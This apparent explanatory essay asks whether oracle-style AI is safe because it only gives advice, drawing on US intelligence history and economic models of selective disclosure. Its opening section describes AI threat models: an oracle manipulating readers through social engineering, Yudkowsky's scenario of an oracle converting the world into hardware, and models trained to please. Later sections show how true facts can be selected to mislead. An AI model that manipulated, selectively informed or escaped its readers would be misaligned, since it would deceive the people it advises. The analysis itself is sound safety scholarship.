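# How advice alone shapes decisions, and what that means for oracle-style AI

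## What is an oracle AI, and why might advice seem safer than action?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that can affect the world only by answering questions. People decide what to do with its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. The proposal grew out of a worry that a system far more capable than people would have great power to steer the future, and that its goals might be flawed. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the oracle as a narrower approach to that problem, because the general problem had turned out considerably harder than expected.

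An AI agent, by contrast, acts. Suppose a hospital is running low on a drug. An agent with access to the purchasing system compares suppliers, places an order and pays for it. With an oracle, a pharmacist asks which supplier is most likely to deliver by Friday, the oracle names one, and the pharmacist decides whether to place the order. The two systems may use the same reasoning and choose the same supplier, but with the oracle a person takes the last step.

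The label "oracle AI" covers several kinds of system. Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, distinguished advisors, which answer the question "what ought we to do?", from question-answerers, which gather data to answer a particular question, and from predictors, which take a body of data and give probabilities for what data might come next. These categories can overlap. "Which supplier will deliver by Friday?" is a question of fact, but for a pharmacist who has run out of a drug, the answer amounts to a recommendation. The editors at LessWrong also note that question-answerers are hard to tell from advisors. All of these systems are advisors in the ordinary sense, because they report or recommend and a decision-maker chooses and acts.

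The leading AI models of 2026 also work as agents, so they are not oracles in the strict sense. But people consult them about their money, health and jobs, and in that role a model can influence them only through its answers. Some researchers also want to build question-answering systems deliberately. Yoshua Bengio, for example, has proposed a Scientist AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

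### The argument that advice is safe

An oracle can seem safer than an AI that acts because it cannot do anything harmful by itself. It has no hands, no bank account and no way to run commands on other machines. Whoever reads its answer can also refuse to follow it. The pharmacist, for example, can ring the supplier, ask a colleague, or ignore the answer. It therefore seems that an oracle can cause harm only if someone chooses to act on a bad answer.

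Much of the argument that advice is safer than action is right. An agent with a flawed goal can take a thousand steps before anyone looks. An oracle with the same goal has to wait for someone to read its answer and act on it, which leaves time for a second opinion. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare the answer with what the person did.

Being free to refuse advice protects people only if they have some grounds for refusing that did not come from the adviser. A patient can refuse an operation, but if the surgeon has misread the scan, asking for the patient's consent is no safeguard, because the patient is relying on the same misreading. The argument that an oracle AI is safe because people can refuse its advice must therefore also assume that they have independent grounds for refusing, and this is the premise most open to doubt.

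Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways of controlling an oracle, including physical confinement, or "boxing", and discussed how hard it would be to program an AI to do nothing but answer questions. They also noted that an oracle might exploit people's psychological weaknesses through social engineering, the computer-security term for talking people into giving away access or information. By this objection, even a physically confined oracle with no network connection can act through the person who reads its answers. This influence can't be removed entirely, since an oracle whose answers never changed anyone's mind would be useless. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

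The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a different objection, about the system's goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he argued that a powerful optimiser that does not share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". His reasoning is roughly that few of the many possible beliefs are correct, so a system that answers well must have some process for picking out the correct ones. That process is a search with a goal. More computing power would serve the goal, so a capable enough oracle might find that it could answer best by converting everything outside its box into computer hardware, which would kill everyone.

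Yudkowsky's argument depends on more assumptions than the objection about the reader. The system has to treat accuracy as something to pursue by changing the world, and it needs a way to change it, which for a boxed system probably means the people who read its answers. The objection about the reader doesn't require the system to have a goal, because an oracle that is merely mistaken, or that leaves out something important, can sway its reader as much as a scheming one could.

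A human reader is a better safeguard the better they can judge an oracle's answers independently, but this tends to get harder as the oracle improves. People consult an oracle because it knows things they don't, and the more often it proves right, the more sensible it becomes to follow it without checking. The reader's consent then adds less protection. Some answers, however, are easy to check even though they were hard to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and for answers like that the power to refuse is a real safeguard. It is much harder to check whether a foreign government is bluffing, and the reader usually has to decide what to do before finding out.

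### Intelligence agencies as a comparison

Governments have long experience of advisers who know things their readers cannot verify. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service that can watch and interpret for them. Martin explains that they do this because a policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot go and look at an enemy's missiles.

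In the United States, the most formal product of this work is the National Intelligence Estimate, a written judgement agreed among the intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, explains how they produce these estimates in *Intelligence Community Directive Number 207* (2008). Senior analysts on the National Intelligence Council lead the work and can call on every agency for analysis, and the result is the agencies' authoritative view. Estimates give considered judgements about the likely course of events, sometimes with more than one outcome, but a participant quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* insisted that they are "not predictions of the future". ODNI has released the main conclusions of one estimate, on conflict in the "gray zone" through 2030, listed under ODNI's *National Intelligence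 Council*.

The President's Daily Brief is a shorter, daily summary of national security information and analysis for the president and a few cabinet members and advisers. ODNI's *What is the PDB?* traces it to the Daily Summary that Harry Truman received in 1946. ODNI coordinates it, with contributions from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and others, and its form has changed to suit each president. Barack Obama, for instance, had it moved from paper to an electronic version in 2014.

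Neither document contains orders, but an estimate of a foreign missile programme can make one policy look prudent and another reckless without recommending either. That makes the intelligence agencies a useful precedent for the oracle, and people inside them have argued since the 1940s about how an adviser in this position should behave.

Sherman Kent set the terms of that argument. Kent was a Yale historian who joined the research branch of the wartime Office of Strategic Services and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. Davis writes in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent's 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, is probably the most influential work ever written on US intelligence analysis. Kent had seen the alternative at first hand. After the war the State Department took over his research staff and scattered it among the regional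 policy bureaus, where analysts answered directly to the officials making policy, and Kent resigned.

Kent argued for separating analysts from the policy officials they advise. Officials who manage analysts use them as operators, load them with trivial questions and let research standards slip. Kent thought good administration could cure some of these problems, but not the bending of analysis towards what the boss hopes or fears. Analysts have enough difficulty avoiding unsound judgements on hard questions without also wondering which conclusion would be welcome. Kent therefore wanted them in their own organisation, with a job limited to service. They would keep officials well informed, draw attention to "the stubborn fact they may be neglecting" and, when asked, analyse the alternatives without indicating a choice.

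Kent's 1949 book proposed more of a compromise than the strict separation of analysts from policymakers that writers often credit to him, as in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Kent held that intelligence nobody used was useless, so analysts had to seek guidance about what officials needed. He conceded that standing too far from policy was a greater danger than standing too close. His fear of closeness grew with age, and he warned a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" to mix with policymakers would "begin to serve power rather than truth".

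The political scientist Willmoore Kendall, in a review published the same year, thought Kent had misunderstood the job. As Davis recounts, Kendall complained that intelligence officers treated the course of events as a tape already printed inside a machine, which they only had to read. He wanted them to tell leaders which factors the United States could influence. He saw little use in a forecast that Charles de Gaulle would come to power in six months, and wanted to know what would determine whether de Gaulle did so and how outsiders might affect it. Kendall also noticed that because analysts were kept away from domestic matters, their reports never considered any American policy other than the one in force. An adviser who avoids recommending anything can therefore still narrow the options that a leader sees.

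For an oracle AI, Kent's separation would protect the adviser from the reader's wishes but do much less to protect the reader from the adviser's influence. Most of the reader's protection comes from the rule against indicating a choice. Kent advised analysts to put knowledge and credibility first and influence last, yet he observed that work done in this spirit had many times played a key part in determining policy.

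The argument that an oracle AI is safer because it only gives advice is weakest where the oracle most resembles an intelligence agency. In both cases the adviser knows more than the reader, and the reader has little time. The introduction to CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014) acknowledges that policymakers are busy, especially when they start their jobs, and that many serve limited terms with little or no background in intelligence. A president can question the person who delivers the morning brief but cannot visit the missile site it describes. Somebody who asks an AI model about a tax rule or a lump on the neck is in much the same position, and may rely on the model more as asking it becomes a habit.

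Intelligence analysts differ greatly from an AI model, though, because there are many of them and they work slowly. The 2008 ODNI directive requires senior intelligence officers to promote competing analysis and, when they take an alternative view, to explain how it differs from the agencies' judgement. This takes time and gives colleagues a chance to object to a slanted draft. An AI model can answer in seconds without any colleague checking what it says.

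Analysts also have careers, and superiors who can hold them to account for a bad judgement, which can discourage honesty as well as encourage it. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that American intelligence officers are learning from a campaign of firings and clearance revocations that only silence will protect their jobs. A model has no career to protect, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing people.

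AI advice also differs in scale. The President's Daily Brief reaches a handful of readers, while one AI model may answer millions of people. If the model leans a certain way on a question, all of them may get the same lean, each in a private conversation where nobody else can notice the pattern. One advantage is that researchers can measure the lean by putting a question to the model a thousand times with small changes, which they can't do with a national intelligence officer. The history of intelligence is therefore good evidence of how a report influences a reader who depends on it, but poor evidence of what happens when a single adviser serves a whole population.

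### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence, in the broadest sense, is any difference that advice makes to what a decision-maker believes or does, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a woman thinking of buying a house asks an adviser about the street. If the adviser, who has no view on whether she should buy, mentions that it flooded four years ago and she drops the purchase as a result, the adviser has influenced her.

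In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. They count it as rational when the aim is open and the adviser offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can weigh. An adviser who openly tells the buyer that the house is a bad purchase, and shows her the flood records and repair costs that make it one, is persuading her rationally.

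Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning instead of informing it. The adviser might invent a rival bidder to make the buyer sign before she thinks about the floods. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. They distinguish both from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and from nudging, which changes how the choices are arranged.

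Their definition depends on what the adviser does deliberately, so it is awkward to apply to an AI model, whose intentions are hard to establish. Under this definition, even a perfectly effective ban on manipulation would leave most influence untouched, including that of the adviser who decided the matter by mentioning the flood.

Even an adviser who never lies has to make choices that can sway the person they advise. Selection is the choice of which facts, sources and options to report, such as whether to tell a property buyer about the flood four years ago or the new drains installed since. Framing is the wording, order and reference point used to present the same facts. For example, the adviser can describe a one-in-ten chance of flooding each year as a nine-in-ten chance of staying dry. A confidence report is the adviser's statement, in words or numbers, of how likely or how well supported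 a judgement is. The buyer may treat "it will probably flood again" quite differently from "it could flood again".

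## How much do intelligence assessments change decisions?

An adviser can influence a decision by choosing the facts, the wording and the stated confidence, but that doesn't show how often advice changes decisions. Intelligence agencies have briefed American presidents for eighty years, and their record should help answer that question, though it is harder to interpret than it appears.

### Why influence is hard to measure

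Historians can't directly measure a report's influence on a decision, because they can see what a leader decided with the report but not what the same leader would have decided without it. Researchers running a drug trial can compare a group that gets the drug with one that gets a placebo, but nobody can observe what George W. Bush would have decided in December 2007 without the report on Iran.

Comparing a report with the decision that followed can mislead in both directions. Suppose analysts tell a president that a rebel army is close to collapse. If he then refuses to arm the rebels, the report looks decisive, though he may have made up his mind a month earlier. If he arms them anyway, the report looks useless, though without it he might have sent three times as many weapons. Asking the people involved helps a little, but leaders like to blame reports for unpopular choices, and analysts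 like to think their work had an effect. Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill argue in *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that trying to link a given piece of intelligence to a given decision is often futile. Domestic politics, allies, the daily news and gut feeling also influence the decision.

### Why leaders set analysis aside

The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin thinks that strategic analysis has little influence on American foreign policy because policymakers have already assessed the situation for themselves. In his account, the agencies' analysis is redundant when it matches the policymakers' view, and they choose their own interpretation when it doesn't.

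Paul Wolfowitz, a former under secretary of defense for policy, described the job similarly from the policymaker's side. According to Davis, he held that officials facing uncertainty must in effect become "the senior analyst on their core accounts". Such officials want analysts' help, chiefly in separating what is known from what isn't, but don't expect analysts to supply the conclusion.

Marrin's argument is limited to "core" subjects, the ones officials know best, but officials also have to make decisions about other subjects. Even on a core subject, they may lack a particular piece of knowledge. In an interview that the CIA published, a former chief American negotiator at the Cold War talks on reducing forces in Europe said he had begun to rethink his view of analysts when some joined his delegation. They brought information that sharpened his approach to individual issues, and they delivered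 it on his schedule. Such analysis fills a gap in the policymaker's own assessment, so neither half of Marrin's dilemma applies.

There is a good deal of friction between policymakers and intelligence officers, although Marrin's account would suggest indifference. According to War on the Rocks, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that their different needs and perspectives guarantee conflict. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises his reasons. Presidents need the agencies' backing to sell a policy to the public, which trusts the agencies' judgement. They also need to feel at ease with their decisions, which is easier if one policy looks better than its rivals in every respect, including how many people will die, though this is rarely the case. A leader's visible doubts can also spread to subordinates and doom a policy before it starts, so some overconfidence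 is useful to the person who has to carry it out.

An analyst who reports doubts therefore threatens something the leader needs, and even good news can be unwelcome. The CIA told Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did. Johnson's case for the war rested on the theory that they would, and he did not welcome the information. Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser, says some officials also expect the agencies to know everything and are disappointed when the answer is "I don't know".

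Jervis's account also suggests why leaders quarrel with analysts whose advice they can refuse. Even if an assessment doesn't change a president's mind, it may sway Congress, allies or voters, whose support he needs.

### The 2007 Estimate on Iran

This seems to have happened in December 2007. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) reconstructs how the National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme was written. In 2005 the agencies had judged that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Congress asked for a new estimate after some members began to fear that the administration was preparing for war. A nearly final draft in June 2007 essentially repeated the old judgement, but then significant new information arrived. The drafting team stopped, checked whether Iran might have planted it, and went back over the older evidence. The finished estimate ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source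 notes, and opened with the judgement, held "with high confidence", that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003.

A footnote to that sentence defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and covert work on uranium, which excluded the enrichment Iran did openly as a civil activity. But open enrichment was the main target of American policy, and how soon Iran could have a bomb depended far more on its supply of enriched uranium than on weapon engineering. The analysts also judged, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at a minimum keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. Hardly anybody noticed either qualification once the opening sentence was public.

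The agency heads had decided to keep the document secret, but Bush released its main judgements on 3 December because he expected a leak and because members of Congress would compare the new finding with the published one from 2005. Iran's president called the Estimate a great victory. According to Bush, momentum for new sanctions faded among the Europeans, Russians and Chinese. He complained in his memoir that the Estimate "tied my hands on the military side" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger*, 2010).

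This is very direct testimony of influence, but there are reasons to discount it. Bush's own view of Iran apparently did not change. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, told reporters in January 2008 that Bush had considered Iran a threat before the Estimate, on the day it came out and afterwards (Iran Watch, *Press Briefing by Stephen Hadley on Israeli-Palestinian Peace Process*, 2008). Bush even cited the analysts' finding that Iran had stopped because of international pressure as a reason to keep the pressure up (Michigan Public, 2007). The Nation's *NIE on Iran Signals a Presidency in Decline* suggests instead that the hawks in Washington were already losing power and that the Estimate reflected their decline. If so, Bush might have held back anyway. A former president explaining why he did not attack Iran's facilities also has some reason to assign responsibility to others.

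The Estimate probably made an attack politically harder for Bush because it changed what other people would support, although nobody can show that he would otherwise have ordered one. Marrin's argument does not account for this effect because it concerns only what the policymaker believes.

Some critics think the result was intended. Michael Rubin of the American Enterprise Institute argues in *The intelligence community fails on Iran* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the National Intelligence Council scrambled to stop Bush from using its work for a policy that analysts opposed. Rubin says the reversal came from a change of definition, not new evidence. John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, said the agencies had either meant to steer policy, which he considered out of line, or failed to see how explosive their first sentence was.

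The sequence of events is evidence against the charge that the analysts meant to restrain Bush. Their June draft repeated the judgement most useful to him, and they would hardly have expected a secret document to turn the public against an attack. Treverton also reports that new information tended to confirm the finding and that senior officials repeated it into 2012. Michael Hayden, then CIA director, said he had spent several afternoons making the two lead officials prove their case. Treverton is not neutral, since he later chaired the council whose work he was judging and the CIA published his study. But he calls Bolton's critique "overheated but not wrong", and finds it hard to believe that the analysts failed to foresee the effect of that sentence.

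Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council in 2007, defended the Estimate partly by pointing to what it implied for policy. In a speech that the blog Emptywheel (2009) quotes, he said that before it appeared, the agencies and many policymakers had thought that only force could keep Iran from getting a bomb. The new finding suggested that Iran weighed costs and benefits, so diplomacy might work. Willmoore Kendall, who wanted analysts to tell leaders which factors they could influence, would have seen this as the analyst's job, but it is also very close to what Rubin objects to.

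The effects did not all favour diplomacy, though. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described early glee that the Estimate would force a less warlike policy, then worry among nonproliferation experts that it would make tougher sanctions harder to get.

### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), which reprints New York Times reporting based on anonymous interviews, describes almost day by day how the decision was made. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Donald Trump that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missiles in a few weeks and might bring down the regime, and Trump replied that this sounded good to him.

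American analysts tested the plan overnight and broke it into four aims. They judged that the United States could achieve the first two, killing Khamenei and crippling Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours. They thought the other two, a popular uprising and a new secular government, were detached from reality. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told Trump that the regime-change scenarios were "farcical". Trump replied that regime change would be "their problem" and remained interested in the first two aims. Several advisers thought he had effectively made up his mind weeks before the final meeting on 26 February.

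Another assessment became public only after the war had begun. In a written statement for a Senate hearing on 18 March, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that American strikes the previous summer had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that there had been "no efforts since then" to rebuild it (Hall and Schneid, 2026). This undercut one of the administration's reasons for war. Gabbard left the finding out of her spoken testimony and said instead that Iran had been trying to recover from severe damage. She blamed a lack of time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026), and confirmed under questioning that the written version was the agencies' assessment.

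Ratcliffe took a harder line at the same hearing. He disagreed with Joe Kent, who had just resigned as head of the National Counterterrorism Center, saying that Iran posed no imminent threat. Ratcliffe said that Iran "posed an immediate threat at this time" and was building missiles "at alarming rates", as Jewish Insider's *Iranian regime is ‘intact but largely degraded’ amid strikes* (2026) reported. Yet he agreed that Iran had been unable to enrich uranium to 60% since the earlier strikes, and Gabbard said that Iran still intended to rebuild. The two differed over how threatening Iran was without a working enrichment programme, and a president could accept the enrichment assessment in full and still go to war over the missiles.

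Lomas and Savill conclude in a RUSI commentary that the opening strikes depended on intelligence, but say it had little effect on policy. They describe intelligence officials as excluded from policymaking. Treverton (2026), in *How the National Security Council typically functions*, goes further and thinks the agencies took no part in the decision. He contrasts this with the Obama years, when his council sent a steady stream of assessments to a committee of deputy heads of departments, who argued over the options before the president chose.

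Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* argues that the failure came later in the process. Trump received the warnings but was swayed by people who made action sound easy, which the essay calls "permission capture". Later reporting supports the claim that the warnings reached him. According to Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal, Gabbard told Trump in person before the war that killing Khamenei might bring a more extreme government to power. She also told him that Iran could block the Strait of Hormuz and attack American troops and allies. Senior Pentagon officials persuaded him that American power would prevail, and Netanyahu and others told him that Iran was weaker than it had been in decades.

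"Permission capture" fits the warnings about what would follow the strikes better than it fits the decision as a whole. In the overnight assessment, the analysts also gave Trump a form of permission by telling him that he could achieve the two aims he cared about most. The assessment may even have led him to stop treating regime change as a test of whether to fight, though nobody can say whether he would have done so without it.

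General Dan Caine, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, may also have weakened the warnings by the way he spoke. He told Trump that a long campaign would drain American stocks of missile interceptors and that the strait would be very hard to secure. But he insisted that it was not his role to say what the president should do, which is close to Sherman Kent's rule against indicating a choice. According to an account in The Irish Times, Caine might warn of a difficulty and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs. He meant these as separate observations, but Trump appeared to think the second cancelled the first. When an adviser gives no recommendation, the decision-maker has to work out what the facts imply and may get it wrong.

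Rubin, by contrast, blames the agencies. He wrote in the Washington Examiner in March that they had expected Iran to retaliate against Israel but had not foreseen the drone and missile attacks on countries from Cyprus to Oman. Gabbard's warning about American allies, which became public months later, weakens this charge but doesn't refute it, because a general warning about allies in the region is much less specific than a prediction of an attack on Cyprus.

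It is likely to become harder to tell from the record how much assessments influence presidents. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with the National Intelligence Council (*US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*, The Jerusalem Post), though a CIA spokesperson said that it "participates fully". Some analysts now avoid contradicting the White House. If unwelcome reports never get written, presidents will appear to agree with their agencies more often, and a historian could mistake that agreement for influence.

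### When advice matters most

The same report can change one leader's decision but not another's, depending on how confident each was beforehand. Suppose two leaders will each order a strike if they think it has more than a 40% chance of success. They receive a report that analysts would be four times as likely to write if the strike were going to fail as if it were going to succeed. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, each leader should divide the odds of success by four. A leader who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, falls to 20% and calls off the strike. A leader who started at 90%, or 9 to 1, falls only to 69% and goes ahead. Both leaders weighed the report correctly. If a rival adviser then presents equally strong evidence that the strike would succeed, the two reports cancel out, and the first leader returns to 50% and orders the strike.

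Advice should therefore matter most to a person who has no firm view and hears from nobody else. Both are more likely when time is short, because the person can't form a view or find another source. By February 2026, Trump had held strong opinions about Iran for years, and he had Netanyahu as a rival source and weeks to think.

Trump had not, however, settled when to attack. In late February the CIA learned that Khamenei would soon be meeting other leaders above ground in daylight, a chance that might not come again. RUSI's commentators call this intelligence decisive for the decision to strike immediately. So in the same month, the same agencies seem to have had far more effect on when Trump attacked than on whether he did. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the news of the meeting also helped Trump do what he already wanted to do, and that alone might explain the difference.

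Many people who use AI models are closer to Trump's position on the date. For example, a tenant might open an eviction notice at night and have to reply by morning, with no opinion on housing law and no way to reach a lawyer. If a model tells her that the notice is valid, she will probably start packing. A housing lawyer who asks the same question already has a view and colleagues to consult, so she is much more like Wolfowitz's senior analyst. This difference depends more on the question than on the kind of person, since a lawyer asking about a rash may be as helpless as the tenant. Researchers can also measure influence on such users directly by giving advice to one group and withholding it from another, which historians can't do with presidents.

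### Can people safely ignore an oracle?

The evidence that leaders ignore intelligence analysts comes mostly from large strategic questions, on which the leaders had views of their own and other people to listen to. The tenant consulting an oracle AI has neither, so this evidence doesn't show that ordinary people can ignore an oracle's advice or that the advice can't do much harm.

The inference also assumes that ignoring advice is safe, which is not true when the advice is good. Iran did go on to obstruct the Strait of Hormuz. By 21 August the Pentagon had counted 774 American military casualties, including 18 deaths, according to Kurdistan24. Being able to ignore an adviser protects people only if they ignore bad advice more often than good, and the two wars the United States fought after disputed intelligence offer little evidence that they do. The agencies' 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons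 was badly wrong, but it suited the administration and became a central argument for war in Congress, as Treverton recounts. In 2026 the analysts' doubts about regime change were much better founded, but they did not stop the war.

In both cases, the leader accepted advice more readily when it suited their plans. A reader who filters an oracle's answers this way will reject some true warnings and accept welcome errors. Being free to ignore the oracle protects that reader least when a wrong answer is the one they hoped to hear.

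## How can advice mislead when every statement in it is true?

A reader with better sources could have caught the false statements in the 2002 Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Misleading advice is harder to catch when every statement in it is true, because the reader can check each sentence, find nothing wrong, and still reach a conclusion that the full evidence doesn't support.

### Choosing which reports to pass on

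Suppose a minister wants to know whether a neighbouring country is about to close its border, and she initially puts the chance at 50%. Her adviser has ten independent reports, five pointing towards a closure and five against. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, which means that a report pointing towards a closure is twice as likely to appear if a closure is coming as if it isn't, and the reverse holds for a report pointing against one.

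Under Bayes' rule, the minister multiplies the odds of a closure by 2 for each report in favour and divides them by 2 for each report against. Five of each cancel out, so if she reads all ten, her estimate stays at 50%.

Now suppose the minister's daily brief has room for only four reports, and the adviser picks four that point towards closure. The odds go from even to 16 to 1, and the minister ends up 94% sure. All four reports are genuine, and the adviser quotes them accurately. But the minister wrongly treats them as everything the adviser had, or at least as a fair sample of it.

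Repeating a single report can mislead the minister just as much. The adviser might put one source's report in Monday's brief, mention it again in Tuesday's summary, pass on an ally's version of it on Wednesday, and cite it on Thursday in reply to a question. If the minister thinks these came from four sources, she again reaches 94%, although a single report justifies odds of only 2 to 1, or 67%.

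A warier minister could correct for the selection if she knew how the adviser made it. Suppose she knows that he had ten reports and always passes on four favourable ones when he can find them. She then learns from the brief only that at least four of the ten pointed towards closure. With reports of this strength, that would happen 98% of the time if a closure were coming and 44% of the time if it weren't, so she should raise her estimate of a closure only to 69%. If the adviser had twenty reports to choose from, she should raise it only to about 52%. The same four reports can therefore justify anything from 52% to 94%, depending on how many others the adviser had, which she can't learn by reading the four more carefully.

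An adviser can mislead without meaning to. Someone who forwards whatever looks newsworthy will report the closed borders and leave out the open ones, which is much the same selection that someone trying to panic the minister would make.

### The President's Daily Brief before the Iraq war

Something like this happened to George W. Bush. The WMD Commission, which led the official inquiry into the Iraq intelligence failure, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the President's Daily Brief and a companion brief for senior officials were even more misleading than the 2002 Estimate.

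The daily briefs contained intelligence similar to the Estimate's but presented it differently. Their attention-grabbing headlines and "drumbeat of repetition" gave the impression that many reports confirmed one another when there were very few sources. In its *Case Study* of Iraq, the commission added that some headlines were more alarming than their articles, and that some articles attributed information to multiple sources without making clear that it relied very heavily on one. The agencies also passed on intelligence suggesting that weapons programmes existed but sometimes failed to pass on later information that cast doubt on it.

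Some of the repetition came from the readers. When an official asked a follow-up question, the agencies typically sent out the answer in the same format as the original article. One official's keen interest in a subject could therefore produce many articles about it, and other officials might take the number as a sign of the subject's importance. The commission also thought that the agencies seemed to be "selling" intelligence in the daily reports to keep their most important reader interested. Whether political pressure changed the analysts' judgements is a separate dispute, and the commission found no evidence that it had.

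Some of the sources on Iraq were lying, so it is not a pure case of misleading with the truth. Almost everything the agencies had on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. But repeating his account would have been a mistake even if he had been honest, because repetition doesn't corroborate it.

The dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes is a clearer example. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength tubes, and most agencies believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This focus led them to set aside evidence that the tubes were better suited to rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. A reader who checked the claim that the tubes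 could be used in centrifuges would have found it correct.

The Estimate's phrase "most agencies" was also accurate but misleading. Most agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but for conflicting reasons. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency relied on the tubes and would not have reached the judgement without them. The Department of Energy, which had the nuclear expertise, didn't think the tubes were for centrifuges but considered Iraq's other activity sufficient evidence. A reader who knew only how many agencies agreed would have seen a broad consensus, without learning that each side rejected the other's argument.

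The agreement between countries about Iraq was also partly an illusion. Western intelligence services had shared many reports, often without naming the source, so several services could unknowingly rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another's findings. The commission gave this extensive sharing as one reason the services seemed so unanimous. An AI model could make the same mistake by treating ten web pages copied from one press release as independent confirmation.

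The commission saw only some of the Daily Brief articles on Iraq, and its mandate did not let it investigate how officials had used the intelligence. So it could judge that the briefs probably conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted, but it could not show how much they influenced Bush.

### Treating silence as bad news

A reader who suspects an adviser of selecting facts can treat whatever is missing as a bad sign. In theory, this can force the adviser to disclose everything. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Milgrom modelled a salesman who knows more than the buyer about a product's quality and earns more if the buyer buys more. The salesman can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

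Suppose every used-car seller has a mechanic's certificate that scores the car from 1 to 5. Each score is equally common, and sellers can show or hide their certificates.

1. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume that each car is a 3, the average. Sellers whose cars scored 4 or 5 can do better by showing theirs, so they do.
2. Buyers now know that a seller who stays silent has a 1, a 2 or a 3, which averages 2. Sellers with a 3 therefore show their certificates as well.
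3. Only the 1s and 2s are left, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs.
4. A seller who still stays silent must have a 1, and buyers treat the silence that way.

Milgrom's own proof is more general. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the truth would. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses his reports can't overrate products on average. Since the buyer never underrates a product and doesn't overrate products on average, the buyer must be right every time.

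The result depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must be able to verify what the salesman reports and must know that the salesman has the information. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can also verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". If some sellers never had their cars inspected, a seller with a bad certificate can pretend to be one of them, so silence is no longer strong evidence of a bad certificate. The buyer must also know which outcome the salesman prefers. Otherwise, the buyer can't tell which kind of news the salesman would hide.

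The buyer must also have the time and ability to take everything in. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman can report the most favourable facts up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the weakest one shown. The buyer isn't fooled but learns less than in the first version, like the wary minister who reads four reports and stops at 69%.

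Real people are less suspicious than Milgrom's buyer. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which one player had private information and could reveal or withhold it. Those players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players guessing the information were not sceptical enough when it was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

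People who consult an oracle AI will find it hard to infer anything from what it leaves out. A car buyer knows that the seller wants a sale and can ask for a certificate the seller hasn't mentioned. Somebody who asks an AI model about a pension doesn't know what else the model could have mentioned, or whether it is biased. If it doesn't mention fees, that could mean that the fees are low, that it left them out to save space, or that it didn't take them into account. The person might learn to be more suspicious from how the pension turns out, but that may take thirty years.

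### Vague answers from an adviser with other aims

Milgrom's salesman could not lie, but the adviser in Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Economists call this "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel showed that it can still carry some information as long as the two sides' interests are close enough. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the messages have to be.

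For example, suppose an analyst knows how serious a threat is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The president wants to set defence spending at exactly the level of the threat. The analyst wants spending 10 points above it, and the president knows this.

The analyst can't credibly give an exact number. If the president believed the numbers, the analyst would report 40 whenever the true level was 30. The president would expect this and subtract 10, so the analyst would add 20 instead, and soon the president would learn nothing from exact numbers.

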